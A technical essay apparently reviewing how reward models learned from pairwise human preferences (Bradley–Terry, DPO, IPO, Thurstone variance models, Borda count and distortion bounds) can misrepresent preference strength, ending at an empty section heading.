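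Pukdee and colleagues provide some evidence of inflated gaps. They froze an eight-billion-parameter language model and trained a single scoring layer on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets. The average learned gaps ranged from 8.8 to 11.3. Read as log-odds, gaps of that size mean near-certainty, but the resulting reward models agreed with the labels on a common test set only 74% to 82% of the time. Larger gaps also didn't reliably go with better accuracy. The model with the smallest average gap was right on 78% of the test pairs and beat two models that were trained on safety data and had average gaps above 10. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to how well each training set covered the differences that mattered in the test.

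Unbounded gaps affect the policy directly in DPO, which uses the policy itself as a reward model and scores an answer as β · log(π/π₀). When people always choose one answer over another, the Bradley–Terry model fits best with an infinite gap between the two scores, which requires the policy's probability of writing the losing answer to be zero. Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that no finite β prevents this, even though β is supposed to keep the policy near its starting point.

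*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can happen even when nobody's preferences are certain. If each answer appears in one pair, each pair has one label, and each answer has its own parameter, the reward gap in every pair goes to infinity for every β. A larger β only slows the growth. The loss also depends only on how the winner's probability has changed relative to the loser's, so a policy can reach the lowest possible loss while giving almost all its probability to answers that are not in the data.

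Azar and colleagues proposed a different loss, identity preference optimisation (IPO), which gives each comparison a finite target. As the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) sets it out, the loss for a comparison with gap g is (g − ½)². In a synthetic experiment by Azar and colleagues, DPO overfitted and IPO avoided the problem. But the new loss doesn't measure preference strength any better. A pair with a single label gets a target of ½ whatever its content. For a pair with many labels and a win rate of p, the average loss is lowest at

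g = p − ½

When one answer is preferred 99% of the time, the gap is 0.490 under IPO and 4.6 under Bradley–Terry. At 99.9%, the gaps are 0.499 and 6.9. IPO pushes strong preferences closer together, while Bradley–Terry spreads them out without limit, and the picks give no reason to prefer either scale. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) adds that IPO limits only the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, so each probability can still drift far from its starting value.

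Fisch and colleagues bring back a separate reward model, which is easier to regularise, and train the policy until its gaps match the reward model's. This keeps the gaps finite, though their size still depends partly on the regularisation. Infinite gaps are a serious problem in mathematics, where the preference really is certain because one solution is right and the other is wrong. According to *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025), a wrong solution often shares much of its text with a correct one, so driving its probability to zero can make the model worse overall.

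Repeated judgements would fix many of these problems, but not for preferences near certainty. If the preferred response's true win rate is 99.9%, it has a 37% chance of winning all of a thousand judgements of the pair, which makes the estimated reward gap infinite. The estimate is 6.9 if it loses once and 6.2 if it loses twice.

Small errors in win rates near 0% or 100% can also cause large errors for other pairs, because two win rates determine a third once the link function is fixed. In an example from *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024), A beats B 99% of the time and B beats C 2% of the time, so A should beat C 67% of the time. If one trained model learns 99.99% for A over B and another learns 98.01%, each is within about one percentage point of the truth. But with B over C still at 2%, they predict 99.5% and 50%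 for A over C. (The paper prints 96% for the first, but its own formula gives 99.5%.) Xu and Kankanhalli prove that this sensitivity has no upper limit for any smooth, symmetric link function that rises from 0 to 1. So the largest gaps in a reward model, which have the most influence on an average score, are the ones comparisons measure worst.

### Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility theorem

Trade-offs between prompts depend on how much better one answer is than another, but a binary comparison records only which of two answers to a prompt is better. Whitfill and Slocum prove (Theorem 4.1) that no algorithm can use a dataset of these comparisons, however large, to select the model the developer prefers for every set of feasible models and every possible preference.

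The proof uses only two models and two prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer to the first prompt, and model 2 gives the better answer to the second. One developer cares far more about the first prompt and so prefers model 1, while another cares far more about the second and prefers model 2. Both agree on which answer to each prompt is better, so they produce identical datasets. The algorithm must therefore select the same model for both developers, and that model is the wrong choice for one of them.

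The proof is correct, but it covers less than the paper's subtitle, "Why Alignment Needs Cardinal Human Feedback", suggests. It relies on people comparing answers one prompt at a time. Choices between two whole models are also purely ordinal, and enough of them, including some between models that randomise, would reveal how much weight a developer gives each prompt, though a person might need weeks to decide between two chatbots. The theorem also concerns the worst case. An algorithm with reasonable prior beliefs, for example that medical errors matter more than typos, could still select the right model most of the time.

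The theorem's most important limitation is that it assumes noiseless choices, so the dataset always records which answer is truly better. If choices are noisy and one link function applies to every prompt, Kallus's result shows that unlimited comparisons would determine the gaps up to a common unit. The two developers in the proof would then produce different data, because the one who cares more about the first prompt would choose more consistently on it.

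Whitfill and Slocum therefore argue separately against using the Bradley–Terry model to recover preference strength from ordinal data. First, an obvious typo and dangerous medical advice can have the same win rate. Second, a win rate can't be estimated from one comparison per pair. Third, they say the model implies a logistic distribution of preference strengths, whereas the amounts their annotators said they would pay for better answers had a sharper peak and thinner tails. The third reason is weak because the model assumes logistic noise around the gap in reward between two answers but does not restrict how those gaps vary from pair to pair. Even if the model were exactly right, payments across thousands of different pairs could have almost any distribution.

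The typo objection is much stronger, and *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives it a mathematical form. Suppose the log-odds of a choice equal the gap multiplied by the annotator's attention to that pair, plus any default leaning towards one side. A win rate of 73% could then come from a gap of 1 with full attention or a gap of 10 with a tenth of the attention. Even without default leanings, any scores that rank the answers correctly can fit all the choice probabilities, given suitable levels of attention. A larger network or more comparisons of the same kind can't resolve this ambiguity. In the proof's example, the developer who cares more about the first prompt would waver less on it only if caring led to closer attention or steadier judgement. Caring may often have that effect, but binary choices can't confirm it.

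### Positive results without noise

Knox and colleagues reach a more optimistic result that doesn't depend on noise. They use another choice between a safe action worth 0 and a risky one, which is equally likely to win some amount or lose 10. The risky action is better on average if the win is worth 11, and the safe one is better if the win is worth 9. People who judge outcomes make the same choices in both cases, but people who judge decisions prefer the risky action when the win is worth 11, even on occasions when it lost, and the safe one when the win is worth 9.

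Knox and colleagues model this second way of judging using regret, the amount by which a decision falls short of the best available one. They prove that if people choose by regret, unlimited comparisons identify the full set of optimal policies, even when the choices are perfectly consistent. The choices contain enough information because the annotator has already weighed how likely each outcome is and how much it matters. This is demanding for annotators, who must be able to recognise the best decision when they see it.

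The result provides less for chatbot answers than it seems to. Knox and colleagues note that, if actions have predictable results, regret and total reward give the same choice probabilities for two segments that begin at the same point and end the task. Two answers to the same prompt are such segments. Their standard of success is also recovering the set of optimal policies, which for a chatbot means the best answer to each prompt, and the order of the answers is enough to find that. The result leaves open how much better one answer is than another, which matters when a policy can't improve everywhere at once.

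Assumptions about the reward function can also take the place of noise. If a reward is a weighted sum of known features, the direction of each preference can be enough to fix the weights up to a common unit, as Kallus notes from older work in econometrics. Suppose annotators prefer an answer with one fewer error when it is less than 200 words longer, and reject it when it is more than 200 words longer. Then one error has the same weight as 200 words, and the choices reveal this even if annotators are perfectly consistent. Theorem 4.1 doesn't rule this out, because it allows for every possible preference, not just those that fit such a formula. But the formula compares prompts correctly only if each feature has the same weight in all of them. With a single feature for factual errors, a wrong release date for a film would lower the reward exactly as much as a wrong dose of a drug.

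## What a separate variance for each item means

Recovering a scale from win rates requires the noise to be the same for every pair. Thurstone's law is more general because it gives each item its own discriminal dispersion, the square of which is the item's variance. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone used two examples to show how ignoring unequal dispersions misleads an analyst.

In the first example, judges agree closely about handwriting specimen A, less about B and least about C, with dispersions of 1, 1.5 and 2.25. B's mean lies 1 unit above A's, and C's lies 1.5 units above B's. The win rates are then

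P(B over A) = Φ(1 / √(1² + 1.5²)) = Φ(0.555) = 71%

P(C over B) = Φ(1.5 / √(1.5² + 2.25²)) = Φ(0.555) = 71%

Judges notice the two differences equally often, although the second is one and a half times the first. The ratio appears as 2/3 in the paper's online text, but the dispersions stated there give 3/2. An analyst using Case V would space the specimens equally and predict that C beats A 86.6% of the time, when the true rate is 84.5%. It would take more than 1,100 comparisons of C with A to separate the two rates by two standard errors, so the mistake could easily go unnoticed.

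In the other example, B and C are equally good on average, but C is much harder to judge. Thurstone supposed that B would beat A 90 or 95% of the time and C would beat A only 70 or 80% of the time. If the dispersions are 1 for A and B and 2.8 for C, and A is 2 units below the others, the rates are 92% and 75%. Unlike in the first example, the problem can be seen in the data. B and C split evenly against each other, so any scale with a single link function would put them at the same point. They would then have to beat A equally often, but they don't.

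If the perceived difference between two answers averages 1 with a standard deviation of 1, the better answer wins 84% of the time. The win rate is the same if the difference averages 2 with a standard deviation of 2, so a Bradley–Terry reward model learns a reward gap of 1.67 in both cases. A model with a separate variance for each answer could distinguish the two cases, but only with data from which the variances can be estimated.

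### Counting unknowns

Case III, which sets the correlations to zero, has n means and n dispersions for n items. One item's mean can serve as the origin and its dispersion as the unit, which leaves 2n − 2 unknowns. Comparing every pair gives n(n − 1)/2 win rates.

| Items | Unknowns | Win rates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 8 | 10 |
| 13 | 24 | 78 |

Thurstone concluded that an experiment needs at least four items. With exactly four, fitting the model uses every win rate, leaving none to test it. Even with more items, the dispersions can't always be estimated. If all the items were equally good on average, every win rate would be 50% whatever the dispersions, so no amount of data would reveal them.

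Each win rate also requires repeated comparisons of the same pair, which typical preference datasets lack. When two answers are compared only once, there are two unknowns and not even one reliable win rate to estimate them from.

Thurstone had better data for *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* (1932). At a Chicago high school, 250 pupils underlined which of two nationalities or races they would rather associate with, for all 78 pairs of 13 groups. An item with a large dispersion has win rates closer to 50% against opponents that are clearly better or worse. Thurstone therefore converted each group's win rates to points on the normal curve, measured how widely those points varied across opponents, and assigned larger dispersions to groups whose points varied less.

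Allowing unequal dispersions reduced the average error in the predicted win rates from 3.55 percentage points to 2.49. Adding twelve parameters would usually reduce the error somewhat. But with 250 judgements per pair, sampling error alone would produce an average error of about 2 points, so Case III left little else to explain. The largest dispersion was for Jews, which Thurstone took to mean that the pupils' attitudes towards them varied most. He warned that the individual estimates were rough and probably had large errors.

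### Different variances, identical choices

Case III can identify the variances only because it assumes that the correlations are zero. In Thurstone's full law, choices depend on the variance of the perceived difference between items i and j:

sᵢ² + sⱼ² − 2cᵢⱼ

Here cᵢⱼ is the covariance, which equals the correlation multiplied by the two dispersions. Now pick any number d for each item, add 2dᵢ to the variance of item i, and add dᵢ + dⱼ to the covariance of items i and j. The variance of the difference changes by

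2dᵢ + 2dⱼ − 2(dᵢ + dⱼ) = 0

so every choice probability stays the same.

Tsai (2000), in *Remarks on the Identifiability of Thurstonian Ranking Models*, grouped the variances and covariances that we can't tell apart from people's choices into equivalence classes, and described these classes fully for Case III and Case V. Cattelan gives an example with three items. They might have variances of 1, 1 and 1 and no covariances, or variances of 0.75, 1.5 and 1.25, with covariances of 0.125 between the first two items, 0.375 between the last two and 0 between the first and third. In both versions, the perceived difference has a variance of 2 for every pair, so we can't tell from choices whether people's valuations vary equally for all three items or twice as much for the second as for the first. Any ordering of the variances is possible if a large enough shared fluctuation, such as the judge's mood,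 affects all the items.

When each judge compares every pair, the data provide more information because they also show which choices tend to go together in the same person. Tsai (2003) analysed this design in *Remarks on the Identifiability of Thurstonian Paired Comparison Models Under Multiple Judgment*. The unrestricted model, in which every variance and covariance is free, still needs n + 2 constraints. One sets the origin of the means, one sets the unit, and the other n rule out the shifts by d.

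Analysts choose these constraints largely for convenience, but the choice affects the results they report. Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández (2007), in *Identification and Small Sample Estimation of Thurstone's Unrestricted Model for Paired Comparisons*, analysed the choices of 96 female students who compared six famous women in pairs and picked the one they would rather talk to for an hour. They fixed every variance at 1 and made the first woman's correlations with the others add up to 1. The correlation between preferences for Nancy Reagan and Hillary Clinton came out at −0.37. Further solutions that fit exactly as well follow from

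new mean = √c × old mean

new correlation = c × old correlation + 1 − c

where c is any positive number that gives a valid set of correlations. (The variance of the extra noise in each comparison is also multiplied by c.) Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández expected students who liked Clinton to be less keen on Reagan, so they chose the largest possible c, 1.10, which moves the correlation to −0.51. Clinton's correlation with the tennis player Jennifer Capriati is statistically significant in the new solution but wasn't in the old one. The same formula with c = 0.5 makes the correlation between Reagan and Clinton +0.32. The data therefore don't even determine its sign.

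A variance estimated under such constraints is meaningful only in relation to them. Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt (2005), in *Structural Equation Modeling of Paired-Comparison and Ranking Data*, had 294 Spanish students compare seven small cars. They fixed the variances of the Citroën AX and the Volkswagen Polo at 1 and all the Polo's covariances at 0. The estimated variance was 1.60 for the Nissan Micra and 0.47 for the Opel Corsa. The conclusion that students disagreed more than three times as much about the Micra depends on the assumption, made for convenience, that their valuations of the Polo were unrelated to those of every other car.

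The data do determine the variances of the differences between cars, apart from their common unit. These are 2.60 for the Micra against the Polo and 1.47 for the Corsa against the Polo, and their ratio is the same in every equivalent solution. Setting all the correlations to zero would let the data determine the separate variances too, but that model fitted the car data badly. Even a good fit wouldn't show that the correlations were zero. When 57 psychology students ranked four career areas, Case V fitted well, but Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt show that correlated preferences with variances of 1.6, 3, 1.6 and 3.2 would fit just as well.

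Correlations also matter for answers that differ only by a spelling mistake, as with Savage's two bicycles. Suppose a recipe exists in two copies, one of them with a typo. Tastes in food differ, so each copy needs a large dispersion to fit its results against other recipes. Suppose this dispersion is 1 and the typo lowers the mean by 0.05. If the values of the two copies varied independently, the clean copy would win only 51% of the time. In fact it wins nearly every time, because a reader's opinion of the dish applies to both copies. A reward model that gives each answer its own variance but assumes independence has to learn either a gap between the two means that is too large, or dispersions that are too small to fit the comparisons with other recipes.

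### What the spread may stand for

Even when the data identify a variance, its cause may still be unclear. For one observer, Thurstone's dispersion measures how much that person's judgment of an item changes from one occasion to the next, but for a group it also includes lasting disagreement between people who may each be perfectly consistent. Asking the same people the same questions again would separate the two.

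An ambiguous prompt can produce the same pattern. If a user writes "tell me about Mercury", annotators who think of the planet will prefer different answers from those who think of the metal, though they might all agree if they knew what the user meant. A clearer prompt would remove this split, while adding annotators would only measure it more precisely.

Uncertainty from limited training data differs from human disagreement because more data would reduce it. A reward model trained almost entirely on English may be unreliable at scoring an answer in Welsh, even if all Welsh speakers agree about it. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing methods that estimate this kind of uncertainty, attributes it to training on a finite sample from the vast range of natural language. These methods put upper and lower confidence bounds around each reward. With enough comparisons, the bounds should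 converge on a single value, whereas a spread that represents human disagreement should settle at the amount of disagreement.

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes a reward model that adapts to individual users. It has one variance for uncertainty about a user's preferences and a separate one for uncertainty about the reward gap in a particular pair, given those preferences.

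A single distribution for each answer also loses information about who holds which view, as *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) points out. For example, suppose answer A is worth 10 to half of the annotators and 0 to the rest, and answer B is worth 9 to the first half and −1 to the others. Everyone prefers A. But if the values of A and B are drawn independently from their two distributions, A wins only 75% of the time, because the draw sometimes combines one group's view of A with the other group's view of B. As in the recipe problem, the two values are correlated, here because of lasting differences between people.

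### Reward models that output a mean and a variance

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, trained reward models that give each answer a distribution of utilities instead of a single score. They wanted to detect hidden context, meaning anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is or what instructions they received. One version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s and uses the Case III formula as its loss:

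−log Φ( (μ(chosen) − μ(rejected)) / √(s(chosen)² + s(rejected)²) )

They tested the method on artificial data in which each option is a number a between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility is always a. From 0.8 upwards it is either 2a or 0, with equal probability, depending on a hidden variable. The model correctly learned wide distributions for the options above 0.8.

Siththaranjan and colleagues then used HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic with one label per pair. Annotators chose the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. The reward model's input didn't indicate which criterion they had used. To measure the effect of this hidden context, they calculated r², the share of the total variation in utility that comes from differences between the answers' means. Multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same number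 doesn't change r², so it doesn't depend on the arbitrary unit of utility.

| Training data | r² with normal distributions | r² with categorical distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

As expected, r² was lowest when the data mixed the two instructions. The categorical version, which spreads each answer's probability over a fixed set of utility values, ranked the datasets in the same order. But the amounts differ a lot. For the helpfulness data, the share of variation attributed to hidden context is 11% in one version and 37% in the other. The assumed form of the distribution therefore affects the size of the estimated variance considerably, even though both versions detect the mixture. (Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that ordinary reward models trained on such mixtures rank answers by a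 voting rule called the Borda count, which the next section explains.)

They describe the spread as hidden context, not uncertainty from limited data. Hidden context is what the method aims to measure, and the description would be reasonable with unlimited data. With one label per pair, though, the loss treats both kinds of uncertainty alike. A larger spread lowers the loss when the means put the two answers in the wrong order, and a smaller spread lowers it when the order is right. A model that often misjudges legal questions because it has seen few of them will learn a large spread for legal answers, just as it would if lawyers disagreed.

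*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) presents this behaviour as a strength, because the model becomes less confident where it makes mistakes. Its network also outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each answer. But it starts from the Bradley–Terry formula and averages the sigmoid over the possible reward gaps. The personalised model with two variances does the same, using an approximation by the physicist David MacKay. If the gap has mean m and standard deviation s, then

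P ≈ σ( m / √(1 + πs²/8) )

The sigmoid's fixed noise sets the scale here, but different combinations of mean and spread can still give the same win rate. A gap of 1 between the means with no spread gives a win rate of 73%, and so does a gap of 2 with a spread of 2.8.

The data do little to determine the spread, so the training method has to constrain it. *From Clicks to Preference* (2025) trained a Gaussian reward model on users' clicks on suggested questions, with a term in the loss that keeps the standard deviations close to 1. *Sample-Adaptive Latent Rewards for Uncertainty-Guided Diffusion Post-Training* (2026) applies the Case III formula to diffusion models, which generate their output by gradually removing noise. The paper acknowledges that a single comparison constrains only the sum of the two variances. When the two means are equal, a small change in the variances doesn't affect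 the loss. The method adds a penalty on the logarithm of the variance so that the network can't reduce the loss from its ranking errors by predicting very large variances.

The network's structure determines how the total variance is divided between the two answers. It computes every answer's variance with the same layers, so answers with similar internal representations get similar variances. This can work well if the network groups answers that people find equally hard to judge. The artificial test was easy because neighbouring numbers nearly always had the same spread. With real text, we have to assume that the network groups answers this way, and one label per pair provides little evidence for checking that assumption.

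*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* addresses the problem more directly, with a proof that comparisons can't identify the means and spreads. The proof relies only on the scale's origin and unit being arbitrary, and changing those doesn't change the ratios between spreads.

The problem is more serious when annotators compare only answers to the same prompt, because scores for different prompts then share a unit only if noise is equal, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. A model with free variances drops that assumption and relies on the network to treat similar prompts alike. Adding a variance can therefore make preference strength harder to recover, even though it makes the model more realistic.

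The proposed solution is to label individual answers as well as pairs. Each answer gets two yes-or-no labels that record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a higher threshold τ₂. If z₁ and z₂ are the points on the normal curve that match the two probabilities of a yes, then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

μ = τ₁ + s·z₁

With thresholds at 0 and 1, an answer that passes the first 84% of the time and the second 50% of the time has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If it passes the first only 69% of the time and the second as often as before, its mean is still 1 but its standard deviation is 2. The thresholds are the same for all prompts, so they also provide the missing common unit.

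The experiments used four datasets with several judgements per pair, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and the models were trained on the share of annotators who preferred each answer. Adding a variance without the extra labels made little difference. With a three-billion-parameter language model trained on MultiPref, the Gaussian reward model chose the right answer on 73.2% of the pairs in a standard test, compared with 71.7% for Bradley–Terry. On HelpSteer3, the figures were 78.7% and 79.4%. The Gaussian model's means and spreads were strongly correlated, which suggests that it hadn't learned to separate quality from disagreement, apparently because a few judgements per pair were not enough.

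The extra labels weakened that correlation and raised accuracy to between 78.4% and 82.1% on MultiPref and between 79.9% and 83.8% on HelpSteer3. But an existing reward model or AI judges scored each answer, and the thresholds turned those scores into the labels. The variance therefore depends partly on how much an AI judge's scores vary among answers that the network represents similarly, which may have little to do with human disagreement. The scores also add information about which answers are good. The main comparison doesn't include a Bradley–Terry model that receives the same information, so the variance may have contributed little to the gain in accuracy.

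*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) learns a whole probability distribution over an answer's quality instead of assuming a normal curve. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which this distribution is a Gumbel curve of fixed shape. According to *Variance-aware Reward Modeling*, the paper's method too uses coarse quality labels, so comparisons aren't its only source of information about the distribution's spread.

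### When the same items meet hundreds of times

Chatbot rankings provide much better data for estimating variances because the same few chatbots are compared repeatedly. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two chatbots. The data covered 129 chatbots and 1,374,996 comparisons across 3,455 pairs, or about 400 per pair on average.

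Ameli and colleagues fitted 30 versions of the Bradley–Terry model and of two related models that allow ties. Some versions gave each chatbot a variance and let the chatbots' scores correlate. A full covariance matrix would have had 8,385 separate entries, so they built it from one variance per chatbot and a few shared factors. With three factors, this takes 516 numbers, and the chatbots' means add another 129. They also needed constraints to set the origin and unit of the scores and to stop the factors from drifting.

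Ameli and colleagues prove that many covariance matrices fit equally well, as one would expect from Tsai's results, and that only the variances of the score differences are unique. They therefore used those variances to map which chatbots perform alike. The top of the ranking was stable in all the versions they compared, while the positions of weaker chatbots varied more. Including covariances changed the ranking more than any other feature did, but treating ties more flexibly improved the fit more.

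In this case, the data identify the variances of the differences, given the common unit and the assumption of a few shared factors. But the variances mean something different here because the items are whole chatbots, not single answers. A large variance could mean that a chatbot writes excellent code and dull poetry, so its results depend on which users happen to get it, even if people agree about each particular answer.

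In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues applied the Thurstone model to language models' own choices. They repeatedly asked a model which of two outcomes it preferred, presenting the outcomes in both orders, and gave each outcome a normal distribution with its own mean and variance. The fitted utilities predicted larger models' choices more accurately than smaller models'. They fitted the variances directly to the repeated choices instead of having a network infer them from the outcomes' text, so the choices identify the variances much as in Case III, provided that enough pairs overlap and the values vary independently.

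Independence is a doubtful assumption for these outcomes too. If a language model almost always prefers receiving $500 to receiving $499, the Thurstone model can fit that choice only with a large difference in means or two very small variances. Comparisons with other outcomes can help distinguish these explanations, but only if the language model's valuations of money also vary little in those comparisons. The spread can also reflect how the question is asked. If a language model always picks the outcome listed first, it will choose each outcome half the time when both orders are used equally, and the fit will treat it as indifferent.

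## When many people's choices are pooled

Ten people compare answers A and B. Six prefer A, each by 1 unit of value, and four prefer B, each by 5 units. If everyone reliably picks the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and a Bradley–Terry reward model learns a gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 in A's favour. But A's supporters gain 6 units in total from A, and B's supporters gain 20 from B, so B is ahead by 14. The learned gap would be the same if each B supporter preferred B by 500 units or by 0.01, because the win rate depends only on how many people prefer each answer.

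Pooled choices reflect the strength of people's preferences only as far as people waver, which helps only a little because people with strong preferences hardly waver. If the ten choose as the Bradley–Terry model describes, with these values as their personal reward gaps, A's supporters pick A only 73% of the time, while B's supporters pick B 99.3% of the time. A's pooled win rate drops to 44%, and the learned gap now favours B by 0.24, though the true average difference is 1.4. If all ten were twice as decisive, with personal gaps of 2 and 10, A would win 53% of the comparisons and lead again, even though the ratio between people's preferences would be the same.

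Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most comparisons therefore favour answers that don't mention the grant, and training makes the chatbot mention it less. This is slightly better for the majority and much worse for students who need the grant to afford college.

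### Borda count

With more than two options, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank the options by Borda count, a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century Frenchman Jean-Charles de Borda. An option's Borda count is the average share of people who prefer it to an option drawn at random from the pool, where a draw of the option itself counts as half a win. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a separate score for each option that training can adjust freely. Then

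r(a) > r(b) exactly when Borda(a) > Borda(b)

The proof is short. At the lowest loss, changing any single score slightly has no effect, which gives one equation for each option a:

Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ P(a preferred to c), summed over all options c

The left side is the number of wins the reward model predicts for a, and the right side is the actual number. Predicted wins rise with score in the same way for every option, so an option with more actual wins has a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace this equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results.

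Siththaranjan and colleagues use an example with three options in their proofs. The last column lists the scores that solve the equations above, with C set to 0.

| Option | Value to people | Average value | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 to 60%, 0 to 40% | 6.0 | 0.57 | 1.03 |
| B | 3 to 90%, 1 to 10% | 2.8 | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| C | 2 to everyone | 2.0 | 0.33 | 0 |

The 10% who value B at 1 also value A at 0. A therefore beats both B and C with 60% of the vote, and B beats C with 90%. A also has by far the highest average value, yet the reward model ranks B first and predicts that A would beat B only 46% of the time. B ranks first because it beats C by a wide margin, which is not evidence that B is better than A. Without C in the pool, A would rank first.

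An option that beats every other one head to head is called a Condorcet winner. Borda does not always select it, which *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists among the problems RLHF inherits from voting theory. Many developers avoid this problem, perhaps unintentionally, by taking a majority vote on each pair before they fit the reward model. According to Halpern and colleagues, this produces the Copeland rule, which ranks options by the number of majority contests they win. The Copeland rule would put A first in the table, but it treats a 51% majority like a 99% majority, and it would still choose A for the ten people.

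Borda count responds to something that resembles preference strength. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an option's Borda count equals the fraction of options that a person ranks below it, averaged across people. A person's preference for one option over another therefore counts for more if they rank other options between the two. But if someone values A, B and C at 10, 3 and 2, A's lead over B counts the same as B's lead over C.

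The result also depends on which options are in the pool. If we add a copy of B with a typo to the ten-person example, all ten people prefer the clean copy. B then wins 70% of its comparisons (4 of 10 against A and 10 of 10 against the copy) and overtakes A, which still wins 60%. B is the more valuable answer, but the typo is no evidence of that, and a misspelt copy of A would have extended A's lead. Halpern and colleagues consider near-duplicates a natural problem for language models, which often write the same answer with slight variations. They describe a correction by Ariel Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. To use it, the developer has to decide how to measure similarity.

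Annotators who understand the rule can exploit it. If slightly more than a tenth of the people in the table, all of them supporters of A, falsely said they preferred C to B, B's Borda count would fall below A's.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the ranking does match average value if people's deviations from each option's average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, and that distribution is not an unusual one. This condition is close to Thurstone's Case V. The options in the table don't meet it, because people disagree far more about A than about C. The result covers only the order of the options, not the size of the gaps between them.

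Real reward models can't set each answer's score independently. If they could, an answer that everyone preferred to another would always get the higher score. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem by Luise Ge and colleagues about reward models that take a weighted sum of fixed features. For some populations, the fitted model scores one answer higher even though every annotator prefers the other. This can happen because the same weights have to fit all the comparisons at once, and comparisons that favour different weights can outweigh the unanimous one. Borda count therefore describes idealised training, and a real network may depart from it.

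### How much value a policy can lose

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always tell from people's choices alone which option is better on average. In one population, half the people value B at 3 more than A and the other half value it at 1 less, so B is better by 1 on average. In a second population, half value B at 1 more and half at 3 less, so B is worse by 1 on average. Both populations split evenly between A and B, so an algorithm that sees only their choices must give the same answer for both, and that answer is wrong for at least one of them.

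Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how bad the consequences can be. They assume that every person's values lie between 0 and 1 and that each person chooses with probability

P(x over y) = σ(η · (u(x) − u(y)))

Here u is the person's own value for an answer, and η measures how decisively people choose. (The paper writes η as β, which is unrelated to the β of the KL penalty.) A method's distortion is the best achievable average value divided by the average value its policy achieves, in the worst case over all populations and with unlimited data. A distortion of 3 means the policy may achieve only a third of the best possible average value. For large η, the bounds are roughly as follows.

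| Method | No KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF or DPO | between η and η²/4 | grows exponentially with η |
| Nash learning | η/2 | η/2 |
| Any method, one comparison per person | at least η/2 | at least η/2 |

The exact form of η/2 is

(η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

At η = 1, people pick the better answer only 73% of the time even when the difference between the answers is as large as possible, and the unavoidable loss is a factor of 1.08. At η = 5, they pick it 99.3% of the time in such cases, and the factor is 2.5. At η = 10, the factor is 5.

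The loss grows with η because the sigmoid flattens out. With η = 5, a difference in value of 0.1 moves a person's choice probability 12 points away from 50%. A difference of 1 is ten times as large but moves it 49 points, only about four times as far. Gölz and colleagues build their worst case from this. In it, about 20% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 80% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The exact shares are set so that every answer beats every other half the time. The special answer is worth 0.20 on average and each of the others 0.08, but the choices don't show which answer is special. If there are many answers, any method will almost certainly fail to pick it.

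If the choice probability rose linearly with the difference in value, the problem would disappear, because the average probability would determine the average difference.

A KL limit can make RLHF much worse. Take η = 10 and three answers, a, b and c. Two people in every ten thousand value b at 1 and the other answers at 0. Everyone else values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. Both a and b almost always lose to c, but b wins slightly more often because of its few supporters. If the dataset includes c about 100,000 times as often as a or b, the comparisons with c determine the scores, and b scores higher than a. Now suppose the starting model writes a and b equally often and c almost never. The KL limit prevents the policy from moving to c, so it moves to b, which has a higher score than a. Its average value is then about 0.0002, roughly 500 times lower than the 0.1 it could have reached by moving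 to a. The starting model's average value was 0.05.

These numbers are an unrealistically extreme case of a general construction by Gölz and colleagues. The example requires a huge mismatch between the answers that annotators compare and the answers that the starting model writes. When the two match, the distortion can still reach about η, but RLHF's worst case is an open question. The bounds describe losses that the data can't rule out, and an ordinary population could lose far less.

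Nash learning from human feedback, the method with the best guarantee, looks for a policy whose answers people prefer at least half the time when compared with those of any other policy within the KL limit. It does this without reducing preferences to a score. This avoids the problem with c, because no policy within that limit can produce c. But the method still uses win rates, and if the ten people choose consistently, it picks A.

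### Working out who disagrees with whom

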